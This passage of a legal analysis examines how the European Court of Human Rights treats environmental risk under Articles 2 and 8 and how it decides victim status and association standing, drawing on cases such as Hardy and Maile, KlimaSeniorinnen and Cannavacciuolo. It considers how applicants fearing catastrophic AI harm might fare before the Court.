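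Serghides's objection rested on a more general view that "no Convention right can serve as a substitute for another", because each has its own content and purpose. He found the omission especially serious for the right to life, because a person can enjoy no other right without it. He accepted that judges should interpret the articles in harmony, but did not think this allowed them to answer a complaint under one article by ruling on another. He listed eleven earlier separate opinions, going back to 2023, in which he had objected to the same practice. Many of those cases had nothing to do with the environment, so the practice is a general habit of the Court.

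The objection to the single-source reason seems right, and the Court's own decisions support it, though Serghides did not point this out. The flood in Kolyadenko came from one reservoir and affected the area along one river, and the judges readily applied Article 2 to the residents who had been at home. A confined source can be extremely dangerous to the people near it, much more so than a mild pollutant that spreads across a whole country. The judges in L.F. did say only that the Court had left Article 2 aside in "most" such cases, which accurately describes its practice but does not justify it.

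Serghides would have found a breach of Article 2 for all 151 applicants within six kilometres, and he thought a report by court-appointed experts would have helped to establish it. This part of his opinion is less persuasive, because he did not apply the test of real and imminent risk or say why the applicants met it. Radina (2025), in *Is Article 8 Enough?*, credits him with arguing that Article 2 imposes a stricter standard on states and that the danger in Salerno had crossed its threshold, but neither argument appears in his opinion.

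Radina argues that the Court should have examined Article 2 because there was evidence of raised mortality around the foundry and because it is settled that the article can apply even if nobody has died. These points show that the complaint deserved an answer, but not that the applicants would have won, since a higher death rate across a population was not enough by itself in KlimaSeniorinnen.

Each applicant had asked for 20,000 euros. The majority held that the finding of a breach was sufficient compensation for what they had suffered, but Serghides would have made an award under both articles. He was also unsure what had happened to the Article 2 complaint. The majority had declared "the remainder" of the application inadmissible without saying whether this included the right to life, so the applicants could not tell from the ruling whether the Court had rejected that complaint or left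 it unanswered.

### Whether Cannavacciuolo changes the practice

Three months before L.F., the Court had found a breach of Article 2 in Cannavacciuolo, which also concerned slow pollution in Campania. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, says the judgment stands out for its focus on the right to life. Someone reading the judgment in February 2025 could reasonably have expected the Court to stop routinely examining pollution cases under Article 8.

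L.F. suggests that Cannavacciuolo is more a limit to the practice of leaving Article 2 aside than a break with it. The same section of the Court decided both cases, and Judge Krenc sat on both panels. The judges in L.F. did not mention Cannavacciuolo when they explained why they left Article 2 aside, and only Serghides objected. The Court will normally stay with Article 8 when a plant pollutes its neighbourhood, but it may turn to Article 2 when pollution comes from countless places, affects millions of people and goes on for decades.

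Doughty Street Chambers' *Andrea Saccucci scores again Strasbourg Court over large scale industrial pollution*, a report on the success of the applicants' lawyer, says Cannavacciuolo established that Article 2 does not apply to pollution from a single identified source in a limited area. This mistakes a decision not to examine Article 2 for a ruling that it does not apply. In L.F., the judges said only that a separate examination was unnecessary, and they relied on older cases for that. Someone living near another foundry can still argue that it puts her life at real and imminent risk, although the Court may not rule on the point.

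The scale of the pollution also seems a poor basis for deciding whether Article 2 applies. Article 2 protects individuals, and a person's risk of dying does not depend on how many others share it. Someone living beside the Salerno foundry could easily have been in more danger than someone in a less polluted part of Campania's ninety listed municipalities. The nature of the activities may be a better explanation. The foundry was a lawful business with permits and a legitimate expectation of continuing, so the judges had to balance its interests against the residents'. The dumping in Campania was illegal, so nobody could claim a legitimate interest in continuing it. However, the judges did not give this reason, and it would not explain Kolyadenko, where the reservoir was a lawful operation.

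A complaint about catastrophic AI risk would not fit either pattern neatly. The danger might come from a single identifiable source, such as one company's model, but its effects would extend beyond six kilometres, so the reason given in L.F. for leaving Article 2 aside would not apply. Scale alone would not bring the complaint under Article 2 either. Climate change threatens more people than the waste in Campania did, and the Grand Chamber still chose Article 8. The Campania applicants could point to poisons already in their surroundings and to an official list of the places affected. Without comparable evidence, an AI applicant whose case reached the choice between the articles could expect the Court to choose Article 8, as it did for the Swiss association.

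## When exposure to a risk is enough for Article 8

When the Court chooses to examine a complaint under Article 8, the applicant must still show that the article applies. Most applicants who have done so were already breathing, smelling or hearing what they complained about. A few complained only about an accident that might happen, and the Court found that Article 8 applied in some of their cases too. These cases are the most relevant to claims about a future AI catastrophe.

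### The ordinary test

In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights restated that Article 8 requires an actual interference that reaches a minimum level of severity. An interference requires a direct and immediate link between the environmental harm and the applicant's own private life, family life or home, so a general decline in the environment is not enough.

The European Court of Human Rights has no fixed measure of severity. It considers how intense the nuisance is, how long it lasts, and how it affects the applicant's health or quality of life, physically or mentally. The nuisance need not be constant or make anyone ill. The Court's guide to environmental case-law cites firework displays in Malta that took place in only two weeks of the year. It also cites a Romanian prisoner whose complaint about the smell of a rubbish tip near his prison came within Article 8, although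 his health had not got worse.

An applicant has no arguable claim under Article 8 if what she suffers is negligible compared with the environmental hazards of living in any modern city. In *Mileva and Others v. Bulgaria*, for example, the judges would not assume that an office and some building works had made more noise than people usually hear in a block of flats, but they found the noise from a computer gaming club in the same block serious enough for Article 8 to apply. Without this lower limit, Article 8 would come close to creating a general right to a clean and quiet environment.

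The comparison in this exclusion concerns how serious the detriment is, not how many people share it. A government might argue that the exclusion extends to AI because everybody now lives with some risk from technology, but that argument would work only if the risk of a catastrophe were itself negligible.

Showing that the nuisance is illegal also does not help an applicant much. The Court rejected a complaint about a car repair garage that its owner had built unlawfully, because breaking the law does not in itself interfere with a neighbour's private life. By the same reasoning, an applicant could not bring a claim within Article 8 just by proving that an AI company had ignored safety legislation.

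### The gas terminals at Milford Haven

The main authority on risk alone is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012). Alison Hardy and Rodney Maile belonged to a group of about fifteen residents of Milford Haven, a port town in Wales, who opposed two liquefied natural gas terminals that energy companies were building there. They accepted the official assessment of the dangers on land, but they feared that a ship might collide with a gas tanker in the harbour and that the escaping gas could form a cloud, drift over the town and catch fire or explode.

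According to guidance from the gas shipping industry, no tanker of this type had ever suffered a catastrophic failure of its hull and containment system. But the guidance also described "a very serious residual hazard in port areas" if something penetrated a tanker's hull. In 2003 the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, took a first look at a major release from a ship moored at one of the jetties. It concluded that the gas could engulf the town, but lacked the data to work out how likely this was.

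The applicants challenged the terminals' permits in the British courts and lost, mainly because they had started too late. The Court of Appeal did consider their argument that the authorities had not properly assessed the danger from ships, and rejected it. At the time, it mistakenly believed that the regulator had fully assessed a major release from a ship at the jetty. When the judge learned of the mistake, he said it did not change his conclusion.

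In Strasbourg the applicants relied on both Article 2 and Article 8, and the judges chose to examine the case under Article 8 alone. The British government argued that Article 8 did not apply either. It said the article covered severe pollution that was actually occurring, or dangerous effects that an official procedure had found people were likely to suffer. The second category came from *Taşkın and Others v. Turkey* (2004), in which the Court had relied on an environmental impact assessment. The government also cited *Asselbourg* (1999), a decision about steelmaking in Luxembourg. There the Court had said that people who complain of a pollution risk must argue in detail that inadequate precautions made damage probable enough to amount to a violation. A collision at Milford Haven was extremely unlikely, so the government argued that the mere possibility of harm was not enough.

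Hardy and Maile replied that they could not show how great the risk was because the authorities had failed to assess it. They added that Article 8 would be pointless if it applied only after an accident.

The judges agreed that Article 8 applied, while acknowledging that the terminals posed no risk in normal operation and that nobody alleged continuing pollution. They listed several signs of danger: the operators had needed special consent to keep hazardous substances, the law required environmental impact assessments, the sites fell into the stricter of two classes under the rules on major accidents, industry guidance mentioned fire and explosion, and the regulator had found that the gas could reach the town where both applicants lived. The judges found that these "potential risks" established a close enough link with the applicants' private lives and homes.

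The judges did not estimate the probability of a collision or say what probability would be too low. Hart, a barrister, pointed out in *Bang to rights* that they also did not answer the argument from *Asselbourg*, and concluded that the threshold in such cases "is not high". On this reading, if an activity would obviously cause harm when something went wrong, the government has to win by showing that it did enough to prevent the harm, not by arguing that Article 8 does not apply. That seems fair, although the judges' reasoning on this point was short and they stated no general rule.

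The judges unanimously found for the British government on that further question. The applicants objected that the port authority had a commercial interest in the harbour, and that no one had properly calculated the danger from ships. But the judges found that the UK had extensive safety legislation. The port's pilots had practised with large tankers on a simulator, and the British courts had been satisfied with the authorities' advice. An expert instructed by the applicants had found gaps in the risk assessment, but only after the British proceedings had ended, and the judges treated his report as one opinion among several. They held that a government may decide without comprehensive and measurable data on every aspect of a project, and they saw no "manifest error" in how the authorities had balanced the interests at stake.

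The applicants also lost their argument about access to information, for similar reasons. They had used freedom of information law to obtain two of the port authority's reports. The reports were heavily redacted, but there was no evidence that the applicants had complained to the authorities about this.

So Article 8 can cover the person living below the neglected dam even when there is no flood. Hardy and Maile came within Article 8 because the state had recognised the terminals as dangerous, which linked the danger to their homes. But the state had also regulated the terminals accordingly, which satisfied its duty and helped to defeat their claim. An applicant complaining about an unregulated technology would have fewer official documents to prove the danger, but a better argument that the state had done too little about it.

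### Cyanide, a cemetery and a power plant

A government can't keep a danger outside Article 8 by never assessing it. *Tătar v. Romania* (2009) concerned a plant at Baia Mare that used cyanide to extract gold. According to the Council of Europe's *Human rights and the environment*, a father and son complained about the plant, and the father feared for his son's health. No official document stated clearly how dangerous the plant was. In *Hardy and Maile*, the European Court of Human Rights explained that this gap had not defeated the claim because Tătar had tried to get a remedy in Romania and an earlier accidental spill had left higher than usual levels of some toxic products in the area.

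The Tătars had not proved that cyanide caused an illness, but the Court still found a breach of Article 8. It invoked the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay in acting against a risk of serious and irreversible damage. The judgment helps people who cannot prove that a danger has already made them ill, but it is less helpful for proving that a danger exists, because in this case cyanide was a known poison and the plant had already had one accident.

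*Dzemyuk v. Ukraine* (2014) involved a much smaller danger. The applicant, who had no mains water, lived near a cemetery and feared that it would contaminate his well. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights cited the case as one in which the evidence had confirmed "potential risks to the environment" that affected the applicant's quality of life. The authorities had also failed to carry out a final court decision to close the cemetery. The Court's guide suggests that Article 8 may therefore cover risks whose consequences would not be very serious. Most successful complaints, though, have concerned a danger to health or physical integrity.

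The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Jugheli and Others v. Georgia* (2017) is less useful to someone who fears a future accident than the cases it is often cited with. A thermal power plant in the centre of Tbilisi stood about four metres from the applicants' block of flats and had no filters on its chimneys. State experts found that the fumes were reaching the flats and that their combined toxicity was twice the norm. The Georgian courts rejected the claim about air pollution, partly because nobody had proved that the pollution caused the residents' illnesses.

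The Strasbourg Court did not require that proof. It said that even if the pollution had not measurably harmed the applicants' health, it "may have made them more vulnerable to various illnesses" and had plainly made life at home worse. The Court applied this reasoning to an applicant whom the court-appointed doctors had never examined, because she lived in the same conditions as the others. It found a breach of Article 8, mainly because Georgia had applied virtually no environmental regulation to the plant. The Court reasoned the same way about greater vulnerability to illness in L.F., the Salerno foundry case.

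The residents in *Jugheli* were already breathing the fumes, and the only risk was that they might fall ill later. The people who lived among the waste in Campania were also already exposed. An applicant who fears a sudden AI disaster has had no such contact with the danger, so she would need to rely on *Hardy and Maile*.

### Why other complaints failed

In *Kyrtatos v. Greece* (2003), urban development had destroyed a swamp next to the applicants' property, and they complained that the area had lost its beauty. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, the judges were willing to assume that the damage was severe, but they did not see how harm to the swamp's birds and other protected species directly affected the applicants' rights. They added that destroying a forest near the house might have been different, because it could have affected the applicants' well-being more directly.

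*Ivan Atanasov v. Bulgaria* (2010) is closer to a case about risk. The authorities planned to lay sewage sludge on a pond of residue from a former copper mine, a kilometre from the applicant's home. The judges accepted that this was unpleasant, but held that Article 8 did not apply because his home and land were a considerable distance away, no incidents had harmed local people's health, and he had not proved any direct effect on himself or his family. They also noted that there was no active industrial process at the pond that might suddenly release large amounts of toxic gas or other substances.

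The Court also rejected complaints from people living near the Temelín nuclear power station in the Czech Republic, though it decided those cases mainly on the right of access to a court.

The applicants who succeeded could point to an identifiable source of danger near their homes, and most could also point to an official assessment that recognised the danger. A nearby source is not enough by itself. The claims about the Greek swamp and the Bulgarian pond failed, although the swamp was next door and the pond was about as far from the applicant's home as the factory in Guerra was from the homes there. The Guerra factory, however, had already poisoned people. The decisive difference seems to be evidence that the source could seriously harm the people living near it. That evidence is usually an official assessment, but an earlier accident can take its place, as it did in Tătar.

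Nearness may also mean that an accident could reach the applicant, whatever the distance. At Milford Haven, the relevant fact was that the gas could reach the applicants' town. On this reading, a person could come within Article 8 because of an AI system in a data centre hundreds of kilometres away, provided that she had evidence of how it might harm her. But such a system might be able to reach nearly everybody. The Court has so far dealt with a danger that affects everybody only in its climate cases, and there it did not simply apply the ordinary test.

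### The rule for climate change

In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights began by holding that Article 8 includes a right to effective protection by the state from the serious adverse effects of climate change on people's "life, health, well-being and quality of life". On its own, this suggests that anyone at serious risk from climate change comes within the article.

The judges limit much of this in the next paragraph of the judgment. They said that in the climate context, whether there is an actual interference or a sufficiently serious risk depends essentially on criteria similar to those that decide who may complain. For an individual, these are the criteria for victim status, which set an "especially high" threshold. For an association, they are the conditions for standing.

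This made Article 8 harder for the four Swiss women to use than in an ordinary pollution case. The judges accepted that heatwaves had affected the quality of life of the women who described their difficulties in detail. A serious enough effect of that kind brings a person living near a factory within Article 8, but it was not enough in the climate case because the women had not shown a pressing need for individual protection. But once the judges had decided that the association could properly represent its members, they held that Article 8 applied to its complaint, without measuring how badly the heat had affected any one member.

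The Grand Chamber limited this rule to climate change, so an applicant who fears harm from AI would argue that Hardy and Maile governs her case instead. She could say that a disaster caused by one company's system is more like an explosion at a terminal than like the combined emissions of the whole world. The government would reply that the Court tightened the rule because climate change may affect everyone to some degree, and that the same is true of an AI catastrophe. The government's argument seems stronger where the feared disaster is global, and the applicant's where she can identify a particular facility and a limited group of people who depend on it, such as the patients of one hospital.

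### The two thresholds compared

The table sets out what the Court has required under each article from applicants whom the danger has not killed or injured.

| Point of comparison | Article 2 | Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | A threat to life | A threat to life, health, well-being or quality of life |
| Probability | A "real" risk: serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable | A serious risk, with no stated level of probability |
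| Nearness in time | The risk must be imminent | No separate requirement in ordinary cases; in climate cases, a factor in deciding who is a victim |
| Nearness in place | The threat must be physically close | The danger must have a direct link to the applicant's home or private life |
| Proof | Evidence of a threat to life, but no proof of individual illness where the authorities have long known of the danger | Evidence that the danger affects or could reach the applicant; greater vulnerability to illness can be enough |

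Article 8 is clearly less strict than Article 2 about the kind of harm. It probably also requires a lower probability of harm, and in ordinary cases the harm can be less imminent. The two articles now differ only slightly in the proof they require, and Article 8 is no less strict about physical proximity.

The best-established difference between Article 8 and the right to life is the kind of harm each covers. This difference helps an applicant in an AI case only if she complains of something less than mass deaths, such as the long failure of a power grid or a hospital's computer systems.

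Article 8 has no equivalent of the imminence condition. The "direct and immediate link" in the Article 8 test describes how the danger is connected to the applicant's home, not when the harm will happen. Hardy and Maile did not have to show that a collision was coming soon, but an accident could have happened on any day that a gas tanker was in the harbour. Their case does not establish that Article 8 covers a danger that will arise only in twenty years, for instance from AI systems that nobody has built yet. The best support for such a claim is the Court's statement that Article 8 can apply while a dangerous activity is still being planned. The Court's guide cites *Thibaut v. France* (2022) for this, although the complaint in that case failed.

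Probability is harder to compare, because the Court has not set a numerical threshold for either test. A "real" risk to life must at least be ascertainable, but Article 8 applied at Milford Haven even though the regulator had been unable to say how likely a major release was. The Court's wording has also loosened, from people "likely to be exposed" to dangerous effects in *Taşkın* to effects to which people "could potentially be exposed" in the Grand Chamber's 2024 description of *Hardy and Maile*.

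This comparison of time and probability needs some caution because the judges in Hardy and Maile did not examine Article 2, so they never held that the danger was too unlikely or too far off for the right to life to apply. It probably was, given how the Court treated the Vladivostok residents who were out when the flood came, but no court has ruled on this.

Article 8 used to have a clearer advantage over Article 2 on proof. Applicants could succeed by showing that pollution had made them more vulnerable, as in Jugheli, without proving that it had caused a disease. Cannavacciuolo has since brought Article 2 close to the same position. Article 8 still requires evidence that the applicant was affected or faced a serious risk. In *Çiçek and Others v. Turkey* (2020), people who lived a few hundred metres from a lime plant failed because they had no proof that its fumes affected them or their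 quality of life.

Nearness in place can even favour Article 2, as in Tănase, because Article 8 ties the danger to the applicant's home or private life.

An applicant claiming future AI harm would therefore choose Article 8 mainly because the harm can be less imminent and less probable than under the right to life. She would keep those advantages only if the Court treated her case as it treated the gas terminals. Under the climate rule, the Court considers how remote and how probable the harm is when it decides whether an individual is a victim, so a distant or unlikely danger could count against her at that stage.

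## Who may complain of a harm that has not happened

An applicant who fears a disaster must show that she is a victim under Article 34, which is hard when nothing has happened to her yet. The Court has a general rule for such applicants, and in 2024 it added a stricter rule for individuals who complain about climate change and a more generous one for associations that complain on their behalf. It has not decided which rules would apply to another danger that could affect almost everybody, such as an AI catastrophe.

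### The general rule

In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights said a victim can be someone whom a breach directly affects, someone who suffers because it affected another person, or someone whom it may affect (a potential victim). Some potential victims live under a law that forces them to change how they behave or risk prosecution. They can complain before anybody enforces it against them, because it already affects their lives. Others say only that a breach may affect them in the future.

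The Court rarely accepts applicants who complain only of a future breach. They must show "highly exceptional circumstances" and produce reasonable and convincing evidence, not just suspicion or conjecture, that a breach is likely to affect them personally.

Judge Eicke's dissent from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment collects the main cases that have met this standard. The clearest involve people whom a state plans to extradite or expel to a country where they risk inhuman treatment. They can point to the decision that endangers them, and a judgment after their removal would come too late.

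Eicke contrasted these cases with a 1995 decision of the European Commission of Human Rights, *Tauira and 18 Others v. France*. The applicants complained about the French president's decision to resume nuclear testing in Polynesia. They submitted scientific reports and evidence about earlier tests, but the Commission held that they were not victims because they failed the test that the damage must be sufficiently probable and the consequences not too remote. The Court repeated this test four years later in *Asselbourg*, the steelworks case.

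The decision on nuclear testing is discouraging for anyone who wants to complain of future harm from AI. Expert reports were not enough in that case, even though the danger of radiation was well understood and France had already decided to go ahead with the tests. They may not be enough for AI either, since how it would cause harm is still in dispute.

Hardy and Maile also complained of a harm that had not happened, an explosion at gas terminals, yet the Court examined their complaint on its merits. The best explanation is that a breach can occur before the harm does. The risk of an explosion already existed, and so did any failure by the British authorities to assess it properly. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court likewise described its case-law as requiring a direct impact on the applicant "or a real risk thereof". An applicant who fears future harm from AI should therefore complain about what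 her government is failing to do now.

That helps the applicant only partly, because the people who opposed the French tests could have described their complaint in the same way. She still has to show that the danger is probable enough and could reach her. In ordinary environmental cases, the test for victim status is much the same as the test for whether Article 8 applies.

### Why climate change has its own rule

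If a real risk of being affected were enough to make someone a victim, nearly everyone would be a victim of climate change. The European Court of Human Rights thought that accepting this test without careful limits would amount to allowing an *actio popularis*. It also refused to apply the rule that lets a whole class of people complain if they have a legitimate personal interest in ending a situation. In the climate context, it said, such a class "could cover virtually anybody", so the rule would not limit who could complain.

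The judges instead set two conditions for individuals:

1. The applicant must face a high intensity of exposure to the adverse effects of climate change, so that the consequences for her, or the risk of them, are significant in level and severity.
2. There must be a pressing need to protect her individually, because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate.

The threshold for meeting these conditions is "especially high". The judges will consider how near, probable, large and long-lasting the effects are, and what they do to the applicant's life, health or well-being. They will also consider whether the risk is local or general, and what makes the applicant vulnerable.

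The four Swiss women complained as members of a group that scientists and the Swiss authorities had identified as especially vulnerable to heat, not on behalf of the whole population. The European Court of Human Rights held that belonging to this group was not enough to let them complain, and it looked at each woman's own situation.

Ruth Schaub, born in 1931, had a pacemaker. She had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day in August 2015 and had once gone to hospital after collapsing in a heatwave. She died while the case was pending. Marie-Eve Volkoff Peschon had cardiovascular problems. On very hot days she stayed at home with the blinds down and the air conditioning on, and adjusted her medication to her blood pressure. Bruna Molinari had asthma and a chronic lung disease, and a doctor certified that her condition had worsened and that this was very probably connected with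 heatwaves caused by climate change. Marie Budry, who also had asthma, said that heat took away all her energy, but she had never seen a doctor about it.

Heatwaves had affected the first three women's quality of life, but the judges found that none of them had a critical medical condition that Switzerland's existing measures or her own reasonable precautions could not relieve. Budry had described only the usual effects of heat on older women. The judges added that the women had not shown the exceptional circumstances that a claim about future risk requires.

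This reasoning disadvantages applicants who protect themselves. Volkoff Peschon complained that from May to September the temperature determined how she lived, including when she saw her family and friends. But the precautions that restricted her life counted against her because they also suggested that she could manage the heat.

Someone who feared a sudden AI disaster might find it easier to show that she needed protection, since she could not protect herself with simple precautions at home. But it would be harder for her to show that she was intensely exposed to a danger that had not yet harmed anyone. Her need for protection would also have to be individual, which is difficult to establish if everyone around her is equally defenceless.

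### Individuals who have failed since

*Carême v. France*, decided on the same day as the Swiss case, concerned a more distant danger. Damien Carême, the former mayor of Grande-Synthe on the northern French coast, complained that France's weak climate policy exposed him to the risk of flooding. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, had refused to hear him as an individual because he relied only on the likelihood that his home would be in a flood-prone area by 2040, which it treated, in effect, as too hypothetical to give him a personal interest in the case. He had a more basic problem in Strasbourg, because he had moved to Brussels and no longer had a relevant link with the town.

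According to a joint factsheet by the Court's Registry and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, it was also difficult to assess whether the young applicants in Duarte Agostinho were victims, because they had not gone to the Portuguese courts first and no national court had examined their individual situations. An applicant worried about AI should therefore use national proceedings to build up evidence about herself as well as about the technology.

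In Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026), Judge Darian Pavli, who sat on the Grand Chamber in the Swiss case, reviewed the rulings that followed it. The Court has since refused victim status to individuals in cases against Italy, Germany, Austria and Norway, and Pavli named no individual who had succeeded. He thought future applicants would do better if they also showed that they had no workable way of adapting, either because the authorities had provided none or because the available measures would burden them intolerably.

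### The exception for associations

An association cannot fall ill, so the Court does not normally let it complain about damage to health. An association can, however, act for its members as a lawyer would, with their authority. In rare cases the Court has also let an organisation act without such authority, as in *Centre for Legal Resources on behalf of Valentin Câmpeanu v. Romania* (2014), where the man concerned had died before anyone applied to the Court.

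In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights kept the principle that an association cannot itself be a victim of the heat. But being a victim is different from being entitled to represent victims, and the judges decided that associations could represent people affected by climate change if they met three conditions:

1. The association must be lawfully established in the country concerned or have standing to act there.
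2. It must pursue a dedicated purpose, in line with its statutes, of defending the human rights of its members or other affected people there, including against threats from climate change.
3. It must be genuinely qualified and representative to act for members or other people who face specific threats or adverse effects to their lives, health or well-being.

The judges will also consider whether the association is non-profit, what it does, who belongs to it and how openly it is run. Finally, they will ask whether letting it complain serves the proper administration of justice.

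The people an association represents do not have to qualify as victims themselves. The judges reasoned that climate litigation is complex and expensive and affects many people beyond those who bring it. They also wanted to protect people whom climate change may harm severely and irreversibly in the future, and who have little political influence over decisions made now. In practice, an association that had to find members who met the "especially high" threshold for victim status could help only people who were already able to complain for themselves.

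The exception does not cover complaints about a general decline in living conditions that identify nobody as affected. The Swiss association's members had an average age of 73, and its statutes committed it to protecting them from climate change. The judges also counted in its favour that the four women had been unable to get a Swiss court to hear their case.

### The refusal in Cannavacciuolo

Nine months later, in *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights declined to extend the new rule beyond climate change. Five associations had complained about Italy years before the rule existed, and they relied on the Câmpeanu case instead. They argued that their members, founders and administrators all lived in towns affected by the illegal waste. The associations had publicly denounced the pollution for years and had joined criminal proceedings as civil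 parties. The Italian government replied that they were not victims and had no authority to represent anyone.

The Court rejected the associations' complaints by six votes to one. The judges first applied the traditional rule that an association cannot complain of a danger to life or health, because only human beings have either. They then found that the associations did not need to represent their members, because residents could apply to Strasbourg themselves and several had done so. Nobody had argued that the members were too vulnerable to apply. The judges also said that the Grand Chamber had limited its exception to the "specific context" of climate change, which this case did not concern.

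Judge Krenc voted with the majority because he thought the result followed from the case-law, but he admitted to "a certain bewilderment". He doubted that climate change could be separated so sharply from other environmental harm, since large-scale pollution also spreads unpredictably and burdens later generations. He asked whether it was reasonable to require a separate application from each of perhaps hundreds of thousands of people. The European Court of Human Rights already had thirty-six similar applications pending from about 4,700 applicants. Krenc would have liked to admit associations that national courts had allowed to represent their members.

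Judge Serghides dissented, saying that the distinction between climate change and pollution was technical and that the Grand Chamber had not ruled out exceptions for other dangers. He argued that the waste in Campania had the features that mattered in the climate case: its toxins build up in food and breast milk and can harm people for generations, the pollution crosses borders, and dealing with it requires changes across the whole economy.

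An association worried about AI could make a similar argument about a disaster that spread between countries and could not be reversed. But only one judge accepted this argument for Campania, where the pollution already existed. The climate judges could also rely on a United Nations treaty that calls climate change a common concern of humankind, and on the Aarhus Convention, which gives environmental associations a recognised role in court. An AI association would need a comparable basis for its claim to represent the public.

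An association that complains about how a national court treated it does not need the exception. It can be a victim in its own right under Article 6, which guarantees a fair trial, and the Swiss association won on that ground too. Article 6 could help an AI association whose national courts refused to consider its case properly, but a win on that ground would not establish that the state had failed to protect anybody from AI.

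### Whether strict standing cancels the advantage of Article 8

Article 8 can cover harm that is milder, less probable and less imminent than the right to life requires, but a strict rule on standing can remove this advantage. In climate cases, the criteria for victim status also largely decide whether Article 8 applies, so a court can reject a claim at the outset even if the applicant's quality of life has clearly suffered.

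An individual who meets the climate test may not need Article 8, because the Grand Chamber suggested that a victim who faces a serious risk of a significantly shorter life should also come within Article 2. Article 8 would still help someone whose health or well-being, but not life expectancy, was at risk, though that person would find it harder to qualify as a victim.

Pavli answers that the two standing rules should be judged together. In Verfassungsblog, he explained that individual complaints are for people who face more than average or "manageable" hardship from climate change, while associations can complain for everyone else. He compared this to class actions in consumer and data protection law, in which people who have each suffered a little can together challenge the serious overall effect of a policy. He admitted that the threshold for individuals is "rather unique" in the Court's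 case-law, but saw nothing improper in letting judicial policy influence standing, "as long as alternative avenues of redress remain viable".

This argument defends the Swiss result well. The four women lost, but an association to which they all belonged won a ruling that Switzerland had to do more about climate change. The comparison with class actions is less convincing, because members of a class usually each have a claim of their own, however small, while the Swiss association could win without showing that any member had one. Pavli acknowledged that critics find this puzzling, and replied that a planetary crisis calls for unusual solutions.

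Pavli's defence of the strict individual test also depends on associations being able to complain. After Cannavacciuolo, they generally cannot do so outside climate change cases unless the people they represent are unable to apply on their own behalf. So if the Court applied the strict individual test to AI but not the climate exception for associations, Pavli's argument would count against the result.

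Eicke, dissenting from the judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, criticised the scheme from the opposite direction. He said that the new test for individuals was hardly different from the one in Asselbourg. In his view, the four women had not produced enough evidence, and the Court should have waited for an applicant who could. It would then have had no need to give associations standing. He also pointed out that Article 34 requires an organisation to claim to be a victim itself. He argued that, by letting associations act for people who were neither members nor victims, the majority had created the *actio popularis* it said it wanted to avoid.

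The textual objection is serious, and the majority's distinction between victims and their representatives only partly answers it, because a representative normally acts for someone whose complaint the Court could hear. But Eicke accepted that the Court could relax its rules if important rights would otherwise go unprotected. He also thought that probably no individual could ever show that a state's failure to cut emissions made damage to her sufficiently probable, and he criticised the majority for not relying on this. An AI association could use his reasoning by showing that no individual could ever prove that a disaster was likely to strike her in particular.

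Eicke and Pavli agree that the rule for associations causes problems if national courts do not follow it. Applicants must normally try the remedies in their own country first, but some countries do not let associations bring such cases. The Strasbourg court would then have to examine complicated scientific evidence that no national court had considered. In Verfassungsblog, Pavli urged national legal systems to adopt similar rules on standing for climate cases. Without such rules for AI, an association might struggle to get its evidence before any court.

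### Widespread dangers outside climate change

The European Court of Human Rights has not decided whether an individual who complains of a widespread danger other than climate change must meet the ordinary environmental test or the stricter climate test. The wording of KlimaSeniorinnen favours the ordinary test, because the Court set out the two conditions of the stricter test specifically for complaints about a state's failure to combat climate change. If the exception for associations is limited to climate change, it seems fair to limit the stricter test for individuals in the same way.

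Cannavacciuolo supports the view that a danger can threaten millions of people without triggering the climate test. The pollution in that case was widespread, but the European Court of Human Rights did not ask whether each applicant had been intensely exposed or had a pressing need for individual protection, as the climate test requires. The Court accepted long residence in a listed municipality as enough.

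But the list also limited the number of possible applicants. The European Court of Human Rights rejected nine individual applicants because they, or the relatives for whom they complained, had not lived in a listed municipality. Some came from towns completely surrounded by listed municipalities. The judges accepted that pollution can cross municipal boundaries, but found too little evidence that it had reached these people's homes. Climate change is not confined to any such area, and the Grand Chamber worried that its usual test would exclude hardly anyone.

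If an AI system could kill people anywhere in Europe, everyone there would count as a victim under the ordinary test. A government would argue that the Court should limit individual complaints for the same reason as in the climate cases. This argument would be difficult to answer, even though the Court has so far confined the strict test to climate change.

The ordinary test is more likely to apply if the danger threatens a limited group of people. Patients who depend on one hospital's computer systems, or residents who rely on a particular water plant, could argue that an attack using AI would affect them in a way it would not affect the general public. They would still need convincing evidence that such an attack could happen and would harm them. But accepting them as victims would not allow the whole population to bring claims.

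If the European Court of Human Rights applied the strict climate test to individuals and also followed Cannavacciuolo on associations, people who feared a global disaster might have no way to complain until it had begun. Krenc's opinion, published with the Court's judgment, gives them an argument against this outcome. He wrote that the Grand Chamber had relaxed the rule for associations in climate cases because it had tightened the one for individuals, and that only tightening the rule for individuals could have left a very harmful gap in protection. An applicant could therefore ask the Court either to keep the ordinary test for individuals or, if it adopts the climate test, to let an association complain instead.

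## What Article 8 requires of states, and what is lost without Article 2

An applicant who has standing and whose complaint falls within Article 8 must still show that the state has broken a duty. The Court has worked out these duties in some detail. It is fairly strict about whether a government has studied a danger and, for climate change, whether it has set goals, but it leaves the choice of measures largely to the government.

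### The duties in ordinary pollution cases

In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights collected the duties it had developed in earlier environmental cases. The first is to have rules that suit the activity and its level of risk, and that oblige everyone concerned to take practical steps to protect people whose lives the activity might endanger. A general law on product safety may therefore fail to meet this duty if it does not address an activity's unusual dangers.

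The state must also enforce its rules. But an applicant does not win just by showing that officials failed to apply some measure in national law, because the state may have met its duty in another way. The Court examines whether the authorities acted with due diligence and considered all the competing interests, and it does not expect them to do the impossible.

Where the issues are complex, the government must carry out appropriate investigations and studies before it decides. The Court confirmed in Hardy and Maile, a case about Milford Haven, that the government does not need complete data on every aspect of the matter. But the studies must allow it to predict and evaluate harmful effects in advance.

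The public must then have access to the conclusions of those studies, so that people can judge the risk they face. When a threat to health or the environment is imminent, the Court has said that authorities must also immediately give the public any information they hold that could help people prevent or limit the harm.

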